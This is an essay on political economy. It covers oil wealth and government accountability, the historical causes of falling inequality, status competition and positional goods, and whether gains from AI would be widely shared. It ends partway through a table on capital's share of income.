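Most governments need their people to work, because they depend on taxes from wages, trade and profits. Suppose two governments each spend 100 a year. One gets 90 from taxes and 10 from oil, and the other gets 10 from taxes and 90 from oil. If a general strike cuts tax payments by a third, the first loses 30 and the second about 3. The second government can also keep taxes low and hand out jobs and subsidies, which gives citizens less reason to complain and makes many of them dependent on it. Some writers expect governments funded by income from AI to become similarly independent of their citizens.

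Kuwait closely matches the second government. Its citizens pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state. Kuwait has had an elected parliament for most of the time since 1963, but in May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Most of Kuwait's residents are foreign workers, who could not vote in parliamentary elections.

The political scientist Michael Ross has done much to develop the argument that oil weakens accountability. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), he reviews the research and finds robust evidence that oil and gas make authoritarian governments last longer and increase some kinds of corruption.

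Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, disputed this. They thought earlier studies had confused the effects of oil with those of older differences between countries, much as Acemoglu and colleagues had argued about income. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself over time and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

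Using the same data, Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that most of those 53 countries had become more democratic as the rest of the world did, and that countries without oil had gone further. Treating the long period as a whole also hid a change in who received the money. Until the 1960s, a few Western companies, known as the Seven Sisters, kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. During the 1970s, almost all the oil exporters among these countries nationalised the companies' assets, and others negotiated better terms.

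Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross counted a country as an oil producer if it produced at least $100 worth of oil and gas per person a year. With a threshold of $500, countries below it were five times as likely to become democracies as countries above it.

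The timing supports the idea that oil protects rulers when the state collects the income, but it is not conclusive, because many countries without much oil, especially in eastern Europe, became democracies when the Soviet Union stopped supporting their governments. Andersen and Ross's result holds when they adjust for worldwide changes in each year, but this adjustment cannot fully remove the effect of an event that mattered far more in some countries than in others.

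The evidence is also about how long dictatorships last, not whether oil destroys democracies. Norway found its first large oil field in 1969, more than fifty years after its women won the vote. The state took most of the profits, as it had earlier taken control of the waterfalls, and Norwegians have regularly voted governments out since then.

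## Was it technology or politics that narrowed the gaps?

Norway was already far more equal when it found oil in 1969 than when investors dammed its first waterfalls. In most rich countries, income inequality fell more between about 1914 and 1950 than in any other period on record. Electricity and secondary schooling spread in the same decades and may have helped, but economists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether industrial growth narrowed the gaps or whether wars, taxes and unions did.

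### Kuznets and his critics

In a 1954 lecture to the American Economic Association, the economist Simon Kuznets made the best-known case that economic growth narrowed the gaps. He reported that the richest 5 percent of American families received 31 percent of family income in 1929 and about 20 percent in the years after the Second World War. He suggested that inequality rises while a country industrialises and falls once most people have left the land, a pattern economists now call the Kuznets curve.

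Part of the pattern is arithmetic. Suppose every farm worker earns 1 and every factory worker earns 3, and people gradually move from farms to factories. The Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone farms, 0.15 when a tenth of workers have factory jobs, 0.27 when 40 percent do and 0.06 when 90 percent do, even though pay for each job stays the same. Kuznets also credited laws that poorer city dwellers obtained as they gained political influence, and he described his paper as "perhaps 5 per cent empirical information and 95 per cent speculation".

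The French economist Thomas Piketty argues in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that Kuznets mistook the effects of a series of disasters for a law of development. He says destruction, inflation, bankruptcies and nationalisation cut Europe's private wealth from six or seven years of national income around 1910 to between two and three in 1950. High taxes then made it hard to rebuild large fortunes. The top rate of American income tax rose from 25 percent in the late 1920s to 94 percent in 1944. In France, the gap between high and low wages was about as wide at the end of the twentieth century as at the start. Inequality fell because people who lived on rent, interest and dividends lost much of their income. Schooling can explain little of that fall, since it mainly affects what workers earn.

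The historian Walter Scheidel goes further in *The Great Leveler* (2017), concluding from several thousand years of history that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and deadly epidemics have greatly reduced inequality. In Japan, the richest 1 percent received 19.9 percent of reported income in 1938 and 6.4 percent in 1945. Seven years is far too short for new schools or power lines to have had that effect.

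Sweden is a harder case for Scheidel because it fought in neither world war. The economists Jesper Roine and Daniel Waldenström found that the richest Swedes' share of income fell mostly before the welfare state expanded, and by 1950 was lower than in other countries. Scheidel points out that Sweden armed itself and raised taxes because of the wars around it. His claim is hard to test, since almost no rich country escaped the pressure of war in those decades.

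### American pay in the 1940s

In 1940, an American man at the 90th percentile of wages earned about 4.3 times as much as one at the 10th, according to Goldin and Margo's *The Great Compression* (1992). The ratio fell to about 2.9 by 1950 but was back at its 1940 level by the late 1980s. The country had become much richer in the meantime, so the simple Kuznets curve does not fit this record.

The compression was more than a recovery from the Depression. In the 1991 working-paper version, Goldin and Margo found evidence against the slump having left wages more unequal in 1939 than in the late 1920s. They attribute the compression partly to the war and to the National War Labor Board, the federal agency that controlled wartime wages. But they also stress that employers wanted many more unskilled workers just as the number of educated workers was growing quickly. Wage controls ended soon after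 the war, yet the gap was still narrow in 1950, which supports their view that other forces also narrowed it.

The spread of high schools had already begun to reduce the pay advantage of educated workers. In *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*, Goldin and Katz (1999) found that wage gaps also narrowed several times before 1950, around major wars.

The highest-paid employees did not lose ground in the same way. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco, 2024) uses tax records to show that the best-paid 1 percent received between 8 and 10 percent of all wages from 1918 to 1939. Their share rose in the 1920s and had no lasting decline before the war. Both findings can be true, because bookkeepers can lose ground to machinists while company presidents do not.

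The timing makes it harder to credit electricity with narrowing the gaps, because electric motors already supplied most of the power in American factories by 1930, ten years before the main compression. The motors may still have contributed, since a factory with a motor on each machine could put untrained people to work quickly, and war orders in the 1940s gave owners a reason to hire them.

Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco agree that low-paid workers made large gains in the 1940s, but they think part of the apparent loss among top earners came from businesses changing their legal form. Corporate tax rose steeply from 1938, and many owners began to run their businesses as partnerships. Suppose a company pays ten clerks $2,000 each and its owner-manager $20,000. If it becomes a partnership, the owner's income counts as profit, and the wage records show only the ten clerks, all on equal pay.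 After allowing for such changes and for the growth of the workforce, they estimate that earlier figures overstated the decade's fall in inequality by about 30 percent.

### What unions added

Official American surveys did not ask about union membership until 1973, when unions were already shrinking. Farber, Herbst and colleagues (2021), in *Unions and Inequality over the Twentieth Century*, filled the gap with about 980,000 responses to older surveys. Most came from the polling firm Gallup, which began asking in 1937 whether anyone in the household belonged to a union. Between 11 and 15 percent of households had a union member from 1937 to 1940, and the share roughly doubled during World War II.

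Union households had incomes 10 to 20 percent higher than similar non-union households, an advantage that stayed fairly steady for eight decades. The makeup of union membership changed much more. From the 1940s to the 1960s, union households had less schooling than others and were more likely to be non-white. Less-educated households also gained more from membership, and each extra year of schooling reduced the advantage by about 4 percentage points.

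The economists then estimated what the income distribution would have looked like if union households had earned as much as similar non-union ones. By this method, unions account for 23 percent of the fall in the Gini coefficient of household income between 1936 and 1968. They mainly lifted poorer households towards the middle, accounting for about 80 percent of the narrowing between the 10th percentile and the median but only 18 percent of that between the median and the 90th percentile.

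These figures could be too high if union members would have earned more anyway, or too low because some firms raise pay to keep unions out. Other economists have compared workplaces where unions narrowly won a vote with those where they narrowly lost, and found little effect on wages. Farber and colleagues reply that a close vote probably means workers expected little from a union, so these workplaces may not be typical.

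Changes in the law provide a better test. In 1935 the Wagner Act protected workers' right to organise, and during the Second World War the National War Labor Board promoted unions in firms with defence contracts. States whose industries were more exposed to these policies gained more union members and became more equal, and both changes lasted. The Korean War also brought defence orders, but no policy of promoting unions, and it had neither effect. Busy factories alone therefore don't explain why the states that unionised most in the 1930s and 1940s became more equal.

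Farber and colleagues also compared the influence of schooling and unions from 1940 to 2014. A larger supply of college graduates went with a smaller pay advantage for graduates, as Goldin and Katz had found. Union membership was a better predictor of the gap between high- and low-paid men. But the comparison cannot reliably separate the two causes, because it rests on only 54 observations and many other things changed over those years.

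### One kind of seed, different land laws

India allows a different test, because the same seeds reached districts with very different histories of landownership. In *History, Institutions and Economic Performance*, the economists Abhijit Banerjee and Lakshmi Iyer compared 166 districts according to how the British had collected the land tax. In some, a landlord owed the tax for whole villages, set the peasants' rents and could evict those who didn't pay. In others, the British collected the tax from individual farmers or a village body.

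The choice between these systems often had little to do with the land. In Madras, officials favoured landlords until the administrator Thomas Munro went to London and persuaded the East India Company's directors to deal with farmers individually. The British annexed Oudh in 1856 and planned to deal with villages there. After the revolt of 1857 they wanted powerful allies, so they gave large landlords their land back.

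Indian states began to abolish the landlords' position in the early 1950s, but the gap between districts that had been under landlords and those that had not then widened. From 1956 to 1965, crop yields were about 7 percent higher in the districts that had not been under landlords, a difference small enough to be due to chance. After 1965, when the new seeds arrived, the difference was about 22 percent. The gap in fertiliser use grew from about 1 kilogram per hectare to almost 16.

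Inequality in household spending fell faster between 1972 and 1987 in the landlord districts, which gained less from the technology, and by 1987 it was lower there than in the other districts. States with many landlord districts also passed more land reforms, an average of 6.5 between 1957 and 1992, against 3.5 in the other states. But they spent only 29 rupees per person on development after 1965, while the others spent 49. Banerjee and Iyer suggest that villagers with memories of oppressive landlords concentrated on taking land from the rich, while villagers elsewhere pressed for schools and irrigation. If so, the politics that narrowed the gaps may also have slowed growth.

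The evidence on yields has not held up well. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen, in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, object that Banerjee and Iyer counted the Central Provinces as landlord territory, although most tenants there had legal protection. When Iversen and colleagues reclassified or excluded those districts, the farming advantage of non-landlord districts largely disappeared. Kapur and Kim (2006), in *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India*, found that non-landlord regions were already ahead before independence, so the seeds may have widened an existing lead.

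There is better evidence that colonial rules affected who owns land. *Land Inequality in India* (Nitin Kumar Bharti, David Blakeslee and Samreen Malik, April 2026) uses a 2011 census of about 270,000 villages. The Gini coefficient for land, counting households that own none, averages 0.71. The paper compares villages on either side of old borders, where soil and climate are similar. The Gini is 0.03 to 0.04 higher on the landlord side. It is 0.02 to 0.03 lower in former princely states, which Indian rulers governed under British supervision, than in areas the British ruled directly.

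Land inequality also rises with a village's farming potential, up to about the 60th percentile, and then levels off. On better land, owners of more than ten hectares hold a larger share of the land, and more households have none. Villages inside government irrigation schemes have a Gini about 0.01 higher. The census covers only one year, so it cannot show whether the Green Revolution widened the gaps. Soil, history and access to markets together explain only 18 percent of the differences in land inequality between villages.

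### Who gained from tenancy reform

Land laws can reduce inequality without helping the poorest people. *The Regulation of Land Markets* (Besley, Leight and colleagues, 2012) studies the effects of laws that strengthened tenants' rights in southern India. When the government redrew state borders along language lines in 1956, some neighbouring areas with the same main language ended up in different states. Kerala later banned tenancy, while Tamil Nadu placed no restrictions on new tenancies. The economists paired similar areas on opposite sides of the borders and surveyed them in 2002, about thirty years after most of the reforms.

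Where states had regulated tenancy more strictly, land was more equally distributed and farm wages were higher. The economists argue that landlords sold land because they could no longer charge as much rent. The buyers were mostly middle-caste tenants who could borrow money. Dalits and members of Scheduled Tribes usually could not borrow, and they lost plots they had rented when owners became less willing to let land. More of them became landless labourers, and Besley and colleagues estimate that the reforms left these households with fewer assets overall, despite the higher wages. Land inequality fell mainly because land passed from upper-caste owners to middle-caste tenants.

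By the early 1990s West Bengal had distributed 6.7 percent of its farmland to the poor, about five times the national rate. It had also registered more than 1.5 million sharecroppers, which protected them from eviction and guaranteed them a minimum share of the crop. Bardhan and colleagues found that only the land distribution significantly reduced inequality and landlessness. Its effect was small compared with that of families dividing their land, which accounted for 86 percent of the fall in land per household among families already living in the villages.

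A summary of *Land Inequality in India* lists Kerala and West Bengal, both long governed by left-wing parties, as exceptions to the usual link between a large Dalit population and landlessness. Left-wing rule may explain these exceptions, but comparing two states with eight others can't rule out other causes.

### Levelling where institutions were weak

Some technologies have benefited people at the bottom without much help from unions or the law. Incomes along Sweden's Western Line rose about as much where local unions were weak as where they were strong. Undersea cables raised employment among less-educated Africans, many of whom work without a contract or a union. Norwegian power plants were opening skilled jobs to labourers' sons before the laws of 1917 restricted private ownership of waterfalls.

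Growth can also weaken an old source of inequality without a new law. In Indian villages where the economy has moved away from farming, fertile soil is no longer associated with unequal landholding. The association is 30 to 40 percent weaker in villages that are near a town or have a farm market. However, Bharti and colleagues found that neither the move away from farming nor access to towns and markets weakened the link between land inequality and colonial tenure or caste.

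These cases count against the view that only politics or violence can reduce inequality. They are stronger evidence that low earners gained than that the gap between them and owners narrowed, because the Swedish, African and Norwegian studies did not compare workers' gains with owners' profits. Sweden's farmers also owned land and ran electricity cooperatives, so even parishes with weak unions had institutions that spread the gains.

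### What the narrowing cases had in common

In most cases where gaps narrowed, employers had to compete for low-paid workers. War orders increased that competition in the United States, as did new factories in rural Sweden, and migration and work outside the rice fields in North Arcot. This is the best-supported condition for narrowing gaps, because researchers using different methods have found it in very different places. But a shortage of workers doesn't always help them. *Land Inequality in India* cites research showing that land in Europe became more equally distributed after the Black Death, but that later epidemics had little effect. When Mexico's population collapsed in the sixteenth century, land became more concentrated.

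Low-paid people also did better when they could learn the skills that new jobs required. They could do this in high schools in the United States and through training at work in Norway. The evidence is strong for gaps between groups of workers but weak for the gap between workers and owners. In France, pay gaps hardly changed while the incomes of property owners collapsed.

There is good evidence that strong unions reduced American inequality in the 1930s and 1940s, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The Swedish results suggest that low earners can gain without strong local unions. The decline of unions accounts for only about a tenth of the rise in the American Gini coefficient from 1968 to 2014, so most of that rise must have had other causes.

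Wide ownership of land and machines appears in both rural Sweden and North Arcot, and its absence may explain why owners gained so much in North Carolina. It is a plausible condition for narrowing the gaps but harder to prove, because ownership was never distributed at random before a new technology arrived. The most successful land reforms came in East Asia after 1945. Japan's took place under American occupation, which fits Scheidel's view that major redistribution usually follows violence.

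The loss of large fortunes through war and taxation is the best explanation for the fall in top incomes in France and Japan. The timing of these losses is clear, but the same two world wars and the same Depression affected all the rich countries, so their experiences are not independent tests. Sweden became much more equal without fighting, although its neighbours were at war at the time.

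## Do people compete less for rank when they are richer?

Wars, taxes and unions narrowed income gaps, but people may care as much about a small gap as they once did about a large one. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and he thought that growth would eventually make wealth matter less.

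Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever others have. They feel relative needs only because meeting those needs puts them above other people. He accepted that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected most people to satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and turn to other things. He imagined a fifteen-hour working week. Some people would still chase wealth, but the rest would no longer feel obliged to applaud them.

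Keynes's forecast of living standards has held up well. Income per person in Britain is roughly five times what it was in 1930, but full-time workers still work about 36 hours a week. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. Absolute needs have also grown to include treatments that were unavailable in 1930, such as antibiotics and hip replacements. Long hours are therefore weak evidence that people are working for rank. But Keynes set relative needs aside without showing that they would fade, and if people work mainly to stay ahead of their neighbours, no amount of output will satisfy them.

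### One house with a view

The American economist Thorstein Veblen had described this kind of competition in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899). He argued that people seek wealth largely to outrank others, and that they have to display it to win esteem. He thought that each class copied the one above it, so a general rise in wealth would only raise the standard that everyone tried to meet. He called the display of wealth conspicuous consumption, and argued that it works best when it is wasteful, because only the rich can afford waste. One of his examples was a handmade silver spoon that cost ten to twenty dollars and was no better for eating with than a machine-made one costing ten to twenty cents. The technology analyst Ben Thompson expects demand for human-made things to survive AI as well.

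In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch called goods positional if their value depends on having more or better than others. He argued in the chapter "The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity" that growth can never satisfy the desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

Suppose one house in a village has the best view, and ten families want it. Their incomes run from 40 to 130 in steps of 10, and each family would pay up to 30 percent of its income for the house. The richest family would pay up to 39 and the second richest up to 36, so the richest gets the house for just over 36. If every income triples, the second richest family would pay up to 108, so the richest gets the house for just over 108. The poorest family can now offer 36, about what the house used to cost, but its offer is still the lowest.

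If a year's food costs 20 both before and after incomes rise, the poorest family's spending on food falls from half its income to a sixth. The family is much better off, but it is no closer to getting the view. Taking money from the richest family could change who lives in the house, but only one family could live there.

The same reasoning applies to political influence, other people's attention and places at the most selective universities. Competition between families shifted to those places once most children finished school. The reasoning does not apply to light, since a lamp is just as bright when the neighbours have one too. It applies to few medicines, and a vaccine protects people better if their neighbours have also had it. Many goods are mixed. Growth can supply everyone with the shelter that a house by the sea provides, but not with its location.

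Hirsch's critics thought he had taken a good idea too far. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, objected to what he saw as Hirsch's central claim, that growth merely raises the price of scarce positional goods. In the village example, that claim would leave out the food. The journalist Timothy Lee accepts that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, seaside resorts near New York, or send their children to Harvard, but in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth* (2016) he calls Hirsch's conclusions needlessly gloomy.

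One reason for optimism is that growth can create substitutes for scarce goods. If the village builds a road up a second hillside, more families can enjoy a view of the sea, though this won't satisfy those who want a better view than everyone else's. How much positional goods limit the benefits of growth therefore depends partly on how many people want to be ahead of others for its own sake.

### Richer, or richer than others?

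In 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health. Respondents chose between two imaginary worlds with the same prices. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and others $200,000. About half preferred the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others.

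People cared about rank much more in some areas of life than in others, according to survey results quoted in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. In the 1998 survey, people most wanted to be ahead of others in things such as attractiveness and intelligence, and cared least about being ahead in holiday time. In a second survey, published in 2005, health and safety were among the things in which people cared least about being ahead. These results roughly fit Keynes's two classes of need. However, Francisco Alpizar, Fredrik Carlsson and Olof Johansson-Stenman found in 2005 that students in Costa Rica also cared about having more holiday and better insurance than others, and that the absolute quality of cars and houses mattered to them too.

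Survey results conflict on whether people care less about rank when they have more money. In 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that respondents' own income had no significant effect. A reader of Overcoming Bias quoted a survey in which 33 percent chose to be ahead with the sums from the 1998 question, and 48 percent did when every sum was quadrupled. The second result supports Hirsch, but it comes from people imagining an income most of them had never had.

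People may also want to be ahead for practical reasons rather than out of envy or vanity. Someone who wants the house with the view might prefer earning $50,000 among people who earn $25,000, because they could outbid them. The survey stated that prices were the same in both worlds, but respondents may not have applied this to things that only one person can have.

*Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), by the economist Erzo Luttmer, studied how people felt about their real lives rather than imaginary choices. It used a survey that interviewed thousands of Americans in the late 1980s and again in the early 1990s, and matched each person with average earnings in the surrounding area. Among people with the same income, those in better-paid areas reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced people's happiness by about as much as a similar fall in their own income. Taken literally,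 this means that a raise for everyone in the area would make nobody happier.

The survey had interviewed the same people twice, so Luttmer could check whether less happy people had moved to richer areas. He concluded that this did not explain the result. The effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours. But Geeta Kingdon and John Knight found in 2007 that South Africans were more satisfied if people living very close to them were richer, and less satisfied if people elsewhere in their district were. Close neighbours may share food, lend money or help someone find a job. Luttmer's areas each contained many thousands of people, so most of the "neighbours" in his study were strangers.

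### Does growth make countries happier?

If happiness depended only on rank, rich people would be happier than poor people, but doubling everyone's income would make no one happier. In 1974, the American economist Richard Easterlin reported a similar pattern, in which people with more money were happier than others in the same country, but the United States had not become clearly happier as it grew richer. A common explanation for this pattern, called the Easterlin paradox, is that people compare themselves with others.

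In *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008), Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers used data on many more countries to dispute the pattern. They argued that Easterlin had mistaken a lack of evidence for evidence that growth did not matter. They compared proportional changes in income, so that a rise from $500 to $600 counts the same as one from $50,000 to $60,000. Measured this way, income was related to well-being about as strongly between rich and poor countries as between rich and poor people in the same country. They found no income level above which well-being stopped rising with income.

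In a simpler version of the analysis covering 140 countries, Sacks, Stevenson and Wolfers (2010) found that satisfaction also rose within countries as their economies grew, by about as much as the other comparisons predicted. They concluded that relative income was "of only secondary importance". Their estimates for growth over time were the least precise of the three, because few surveys had asked the same question over several decades.

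O'Connor (2026), who worked with Easterlin, defends him in *The Easterlin Paradox*. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a short series of surveys can make it look as if growth raises happiness even if happiness has no long-run trend. O'Connor thinks researchers need at least ten years of data, preferably more. He also treats 13 countries separately, mostly because their surveys began after communism collapsed and cover only the recovery. In Nigeria, income per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

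O'Connor reports that even the largest effect he and Easterlin estimated was small. If a country grew one percentage point faster every year, its average happiness would take about 100 years to rise by one point on a scale of about ten. But a century of such growth would make the country only about 2.7 times richer than it would otherwise have been. According to figures in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (2026) by Ekaterina Oparina, Andrew Clark and Richard Layard, a person 2.7 times richer than another is on average about 0.4 points happier. The largest long-run estimate is therefore bigger than the happiness gap between people whose incomes differ by the same ratio. The dispute is partly about whether such an effect is small and partly about the other long-run estimates, which are lower and often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

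Oparina and colleagues reached a middle position using surveys of more than 150 countries from 2009 to 2019. In low-income countries, growth was associated with greater happiness, even after they adjusted for health, freedom, corruption and other social conditions. In high-income countries, they found no significant link between income growth and changes in happiness. Eleven years is short by O'Connor's standards, though the researchers adjusted for unemployment to reduce the effect of booms and recessions.

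These results are consistent with Keynes's idea that absolute needs matter most at low incomes, but they are weak evidence of how hard people compete. Average happiness could stay flat because people get used to comfort, or because growth brings pollution and congestion. Better food and medicine could also raise happiness while people compete for rank as hard as ever.

### Growing up secure

Research on values gives Keynes more support. In 1970 the American political scientist Ronald Inglehart used surveys in six west European countries to compare what people wanted from their governments. He called people materialists if they gave priority to order and stable prices, and post-materialists if they gave priority to free speech and a greater say in decisions. He reported in 2008 that materialists had outnumbered post-materialists by 12 to 1 among people aged 65 or older, but that post-materialists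 had been slightly more numerous among those under 25.

Inglehart's explanation was that the older people had grown up with war and poverty, and the younger ones in peace and prosperity. Later surveys supported this over the alternative that people become more materialist as they age, because each generation largely kept its priorities as it grew older.

Inglehart and Welzel, in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, argue that secure people value individual autonomy more and state authority less. Someone who worries about food or violence has more reason than a secure person to obey a powerful protector and conform to the group that provides help. Inglehart and Welzel base much of this argument on the World Values Survey, which they report covered 97 countries with almost 90 percent of the world's population (Inglehart and Welzel 2011).

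If they are right, abundance can weaken a hierarchy without narrowing the gaps in income. A landowner can be ten times richer than a labourer and still have less power over him once the labourer no longer feels obliged to take off his hat. Many Dalits in Punjab had gained this kind of independence, although few of them owned land.

However, people who don't defer to the rich may still want to be rich. People can also compete through self-expression, for instance by travelling to unusual places or liking obscure music. And in this theory the cause is security, which does not always increase with national income. Inglehart (2018) argues in *Cultural Evolution* that insecurity encourages xenophobia and deference to strong leaders, and that recent decades have brought an authoritarian reaction. A country could therefore become both richer and more deferential if many of its people feared losing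 their jobs or homes.

### More than one ladder

People can also choose which rankings to care about. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that self-esteem depends on comparison, so if a society equalised one thing, people would compare themselves on another. He thought the best way to prevent large differences in self-esteem was for people to disagree about which comparisons matter. An accountant may care little about earning less than a lawyer if she is the best singer in her choir.

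If ten people compete in one activity, only one comes first, but if they compete in ten and their results in one are unrelated to their results in the others, each person has a 65 percent chance of coming first in at least one. Richer societies probably offer more activities, because people have the time and money for choirs, chess clubs and amateur football, and the internet helps those with rare interests find one another.

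Some evidence suggests that these smaller rankings matter. In *The Local-Ladder Effect* (2012), the psychologist Cameron Anderson and his co-authors reported four studies in which the respect people received from friends, classmates or colleagues predicted their well-being better than their socioeconomic status did. One study followed business students after graduation and found that their well-being rose or fell with their standing in their new groups. The studies relied heavily on students, who may worry less about money than people with rent to pay and children to support.

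Separate hierarchies also help less if the same people rise in all of them. Money can buy singing lessons, a chess coach and time to practise, so results in different activities are somewhat related. Some contests are also hard to avoid. A chess player can ignore golf, but tenants have to compete on income with others who want the same flat.

### The share that goes to status

Hirsch predicted that families would spend a growing share of their income on positional goods as they became richer. This would happen in the village if each family were willing to pay 40 percent of what it had left after buying food. When incomes tripled, the price of the view would rise from 40 to 136, and the share of income the richest family spent on it would rise from 31 to 35 percent.

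But Brekke, Howarth and Nyborg (1998), in *Are there Social Limits to Growth?*, show that the share can just as easily fall. As everyone gets richer, rivals spend more, so each step up in rank costs more. Some people will pay the higher price, and others will decide that they would rather have a better dinner. In their model, people buy ordinary goods for their own sake and other goods only for status, and the result is

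status spending = *k* × (ordinary spending)^(1/σ)

Here *k* reflects how much people care about status, and σ is again the elasticity of substitution, now between status and ordinary goods. The table shows a society that initially spends 80 on ordinary goods and 20 on status, a fifth of the total, as its ordinary spending quadruples to 320.

| σ | Status spending at the end | Share of all spending |
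|---|---|---|
| 2 (people readily accept ordinary goods instead) | 40 | 11 percent |
| 1 | 80 | 20 percent |
| 2/3 (they are reluctant to) | 160 | 33 percent |

Theory alone can't determine which row is right. Poor societies can spend heavily on rank. Brekke and his co-authors cite the potlatch, a ceremony at which Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest gave away or destroyed property. A chief might burn blankets or a canoe, and a rival who could not soon destroy as much lost influence. They also cite Adam Smith's observation that in eighteenth-century England even people with little money would have been ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes and a linen shirt.

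Nobody has measured the total share that modern societies spend on status, partly because most purchases serve two purposes. A sports car, for example, is both comfortable and impressive. The closest evidence covers only particular kinds of spending. *Conspicuous Consumption and Race* (2009), by the economists Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Nikolai Roussanov, examines American households' spending on clothes, jewellery and cars, which other people can easily see. Black and Hispanic households spent a larger share on these goods than white households with similar incomes. But within each group, households spent less on them in states where their group was richer. The economists argue that people in a poor community have more to gain from showing that they are not poor themselves. This suggests that growth reduces the share of income people spend on visible display.

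American families spent 14 percent of their budgets on clothing in 1901 and 4 percent a century later, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cheaper textiles explain much of that fall, so it is weak evidence that people care less about how they look. Over the same period, the share spent on housing rose from 23 to 33 percent. Bigger and better-equipped homes account for some of the increase, but location seems to have become more expensive too. *No Price Like Home* (2017), by Katharina Knoll, Moritz Schularick and Thomas Steger, found that rising land prices explain about 80 percent of the increase in house prices in 14 rich countries since the Second World War.

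Land prices are the best support for Hirsch's prediction, though they do not show that people are paying for rank. Planning rules keep land scarce in many cities, and a flat near good jobs is worth more even to someone who doesn't care about rank.

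## Would wealth from AI spread as earlier wealth did?

Some people building AI also expect land to become more expensive. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that AI would make many goods much cheaper but might greatly raise the price of luxuries and "a few inherently limited resources like land". Altman is still a prominent believer in abundance. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published a few months later, he predicted that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s and that, with good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else".

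Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, goes further. In June 2026 he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis that AI and robots would make so much that "they'll run out of things to do for humans", and that money would "stop being relevant at some point in the future". *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the conversation came out the day before SpaceX first sold shares to the public, a sale that took Musk's wealth past $1.1 trillion. In its *Master Plan Part IV* (2025), Tesla promises growth "shared by all" and the "elimination of scarcity".

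Altman is less sure that the gains will be shared. In *Three Observations* he wrote that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that AI would bring "extreme abundance" and also dramatically change how income is split between labour and capital.

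People who think AI will make distribution unimportant may mean that goods will be almost free, that a little redistribution would give everyone enough, or that it does not matter if others have vastly more. Each could be true while the others are false.

### Cheap goods and small taxes

Musk argues that money will stop mattering because output will grow much faster than the money supply, so prices will fall. If prices fell to a hundredth of their present level, someone with $1,000 could buy what now costs $100,000, and someone with $1 million could buy what now costs $100 million. Someone with no savings who had lost their job to a robot still couldn't buy anything.

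Musk seems to accept this, because he wants the American government to send everyone regular cheques. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026) quotes his prediction that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want". Robots could build far more flats, but each building has only one top floor, so a penthouse is partly a positional good.

The Indian economist Sanjeev Sanyal replied that such payments would bankrupt any government that tried them. Whether he is right depends on how much AI raises output. Paying everyone today's average income would take all of today's output, but only about 6 percent of total output if output per person were sixteen times higher. The claim that modest redistribution would suffice is therefore the easiest of the three to defend in theory. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Dos Capital* that a very small tax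 would let everyone live in wealth that people cannot now imagine.

A government still has to collect the tax and distribute the money. Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Fortune she was worried that people who gain from AI would later ask why they had to pay for other people's problems. Whether people without economic power could keep such payments coming is a political question. An American tax would also not help a garment worker in Bangladesh unless Americans chose to send the money abroad.

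The claim that large gaps in wealth don't matter is partly a value judgement. Mowshowitz says he would happily live with a thousand times his present wealth while other people owned galaxies, though he grants that people are often right to fear inequality because wealth turns into power. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would object to such gaps even if everyone had a real income of $10 million a year.

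### A hundred times as many machines

How AI changes the division of income depends mainly on how well machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Goldin and Katz used to compare graduates with other workers. If firms pay for each worker and each machine what one more would add to output, then

capital's share = *a* × K^r ÷ (*a* × K^r + 1 − *a*), where r = 1 − 1/σ

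K is the amount of capital per worker, and *a* is a weight that equals capital's share when K is 1. Suppose *a* is one third, the number of workers stays the same, and K rises from 1 to 100. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so K^r falls from 1 to 0.01 and capital's share falls from 33 percent to 0.5 percent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, so K^r rises to 10 and capital's share rises to 83 percent. The table shows what happens to an economy that starts with an output of 100.

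| How well machines replace workers | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income | Capital's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines arrive | 100 | 67 | 33 | 33 percent |
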